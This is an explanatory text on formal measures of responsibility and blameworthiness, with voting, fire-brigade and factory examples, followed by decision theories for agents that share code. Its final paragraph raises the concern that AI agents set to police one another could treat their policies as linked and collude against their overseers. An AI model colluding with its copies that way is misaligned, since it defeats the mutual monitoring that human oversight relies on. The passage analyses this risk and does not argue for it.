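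After the fire, we might ask how much each caller contributed to the brigade's arrival. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

$\frac{1}{k+1}$

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause alone. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. They use the original Halpern-Pearl definition of a cause, which lets the analyst suppose that other agents acted differently.

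If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before any one vote decides the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so those voters have a degree of 1 each, while the five losing voters have 0. If all three neighbours call the fire brigade, each has a degree of 1/3.

The degrees need not add up to 1. They total 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, because they measure how close the outcome was to depending on each voter rather than dividing a fixed amount of responsibility. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. It is also useful in engineering. If each component has a degree of 1/3 for a system's success, the system can survive the failure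 of any two.

Degree of responsibility, like actual causation, depends on the choice of variables. In the rock-throwing example, Suzy's degree is 1 if the model records which rock hits the bottle and 1/2 if it does not. Chockler and Halpern add that her degree is 1/2 even in the fuller model if the analyst refuses to consider a situation in which Billy's accurate throw misses.

A degree of responsibility assumes that the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected before acting, given what it knew or ought to have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

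The same calculation works for good outcomes. A neighbour who calls in the symmetric equilibrium will turn out to be the only caller with probability 0.1, one of two with probability 0.432, and one of three with probability 0.468. The expected degree of responsibility is

$0.1 \times 1 + 0.432 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.468 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.47$

This is nearly five times as much as the call raises the chance that the brigade comes, because the neighbour gets partial credit even when someone else also called.

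### Blameworthiness of individuals and groups

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no such partial credit. Their degree of blameworthiness depends on how much an agent could have reduced the probability of a bad outcome, and on how costly it would have been to do so. For an action a and an alternative a′, it is

$\delta \cdot \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}$

δ is how much more likely the outcome is under a than under a′, or 0 if it is no more likely. c is the cost of an action, and N is a number larger than any cost. A larger N makes costs count for less. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value across all alternatives.

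The cost term explains why we do not usually blame Bob for letting Tom die if Bob could have saved him only by giving up his own life. The δ term excludes outcomes that the agent could not have prevented. Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of 0.2. An agent who does nothing is not blameworthy for the five deaths and, ignoring costs, is blameworthy to degree 0.8 for the sixth.

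Judging agents' blameworthiness by how much they could have done to prevent a harm creates a problem when several agents cause the harm together. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, fish stocks collapse if more than a few fishermen overfish, and all of them do. A fisherman who was justifiably confident that the others would overfish could have done little to prevent the collapse, so his blameworthiness is low. If all N fishermen had the same belief, each one's blameworthiness could be much less than the 1/N that seems fair. Yet the group's blameworthiness is close to 1, because together they could easily have prevented the collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using Chockler and Halpern's measures to divide the group's blameworthiness among the fishermen, but leave the details to further research.

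In 2019, Meir Friedenberg and Halpern proposed a different way to share blame. They assign a degree of blameworthiness to each group of agents, then divide it among individuals using the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Each agent's share is the average amount by which it raises the group's blameworthiness when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time.

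Suppose three factories each release enough waste to poison a river. One or two of them could not have prevented the harm, but all three together could have. Whichever factory joins the group last therefore raises the group's blameworthiness from 0 to 1. Each factory is last in a third of the possible joining orders, so each gets 1/3 of the blame.

The table compares the measures for bad outcomes, without costs and on the assumption that each agent knew what the others would do. In each election, the group includes only the winning voters.

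| Case | Responsibility of each agent | Blameworthiness of each agent | Blameworthiness of the group | Each agent's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/11 |
| 6–5 vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Three factories | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

Under individual blameworthiness, an overdetermined harm is nobody's fault. The Shapley shares always add up to the group's total, so they suit questions such as how to split a fine. But they give a decisive voter in the 6–5 election only 1/6, even though that voter could have changed the result alone. The degree of responsibility reflects that ability, but it cannot be used directly as a share.

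Hammond and colleagues suggest that an agent in a causal game may also be partly to blame for harm another agent causes, if the first agent's choice of policy made the harmful action the second agent's only rational response.

### Copies that share a policy

In a variant of this example, three copies of one smoke-detection program replace the neighbours, and each copy can call the fire brigade for free. Their shared policy is to call whenever they detect smoke. If an engineer disconnects one copy's phone line, the other two still call and the brigade comes. If the engineer instead changes the shared policy so that the program never calls, the house burns down.

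If the decision is the policy that the copies share, this is the OR model with the three calls as mediators. There is therefore an ICI on the three calls together but not on any one or two of them, and there is also an ICI on the brigade's arrival. If the decision is one copy's action and the other copies' policies are fixed, there is no ICI on the arrival.

Mechanism nodes show the difference. Each copy has a node for its action and a mechanism node for its policy, and the program's source code is a common cause of all three policies. Disconnecting a phone line changes one action, while updating the source code changes every policy and therefore every action. Both are ordinary physical interventions, so an engineer can choose the one that matches the change being considered. It is harder to say which change a copy should consider when it makes its own decision.

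In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) study this question using a prisoner's dilemma between twins who know that they run identical source code. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. MacDermott and colleagues draw the game in two ways. In the physical version, changing one player's policy does not change the twin's. In the logical version, changing one player's policy means that the shared code produces a different policy wherever it runs, so an arrow leads from the player's policy to the twin's.

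| Decision theory | Change the agent considers | Choice against its twin |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | An intervention on its own action | Defect |
| Updateless causal | An intervention on its own policy in the physical version | Defect |
| Evidential | Learning that it has taken a particular action | Cooperate |
| Functional | An intervention on its policy in the logical version | Cooperate |

An updateless agent picks a whole policy without first considering what it has observed. The second row shows that choosing a policy instead of an action is not enough to produce cooperation. The agent also has to treat its twin's policy as depending on its own.

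The choice of theory affects the smoke detectors if each call costs the copy that makes it 0.1. A copy that follows causal decision theory and expects the others to call will stay silent. The others reason in the same way, so nobody calls. If it expects them to stay silent, it calls, and so do they. If the copies randomise independently, the only expectation that matches their behaviour is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each stays silent with probability 0.316. Functional decision theory instead chooses one q for all three copies, to maximise

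$1 - q^3 - 0.1(1 - q)$

The best q is about 0.183. The brigade then fails to come with probability 0.006, and each copy gets 0.912 on average instead of 0.9. The gain comes from counting the policy's effect on all three calls, not just one.

### The dispute over which intervention to consider

Supporters of causal decision theory argue that an agent should choose an action for its effects, and one twin's action has no effect on the other's. MacDermott and colleagues grant that any other reason for choosing seems "intuitively bizarre". Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call causal decision theory the academic standard, but object that it recommends low-scoring actions in a broad class of problems where high scores are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that the agent intervene on a logical fact about what its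 decision function outputs, instead of a physical fact about what its body does.

Critics of causal decision theory often cite a problem involving a predictor. In one version, a player sees two transparent boxes, one of which contains $1,000. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, has put $1 million in the other box only if it expected the player to take just that box if it was full. A player who sees the million can gain an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes, and both causal and evidential decision theory recommend doing so. But players who would take both usually find the second box empty. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that these players win about $11,000 on average, compared with $990,010 for players committed to leaving the $1,000 when they see the million.

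Updateless causal decision theory, which chooses a policy, does as well as functional decision theory in this problem because the prediction depends on the player's policy even in the physical version. The twin problem is a harder test because one player's policy depends on the other's only in the logical version.

That version relies on logical interventions, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to learn their effects, even in principle, because there is no formal theory of logical causation. By contrast, an agent could in principle learn the effects of an action from a randomised experiment, and what an action is evidence of by observing similar agents. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless form of evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute. It needs only statistical information and disagrees with functional decision theory mainly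 on problems that philosophers consider poorly defined.

The dispute matters for incentive analysis because earlier work assumed that agents follow causal decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues expect agents with other decision theories to have different incentives. This is especially relevant to AI systems because developers can copy their code and weights exactly. Some safety proposals have several AI agents police one another, in the hope that each will do best by exposing the others. Agents that treat their policies as linked might instead cooperate against their overseers.
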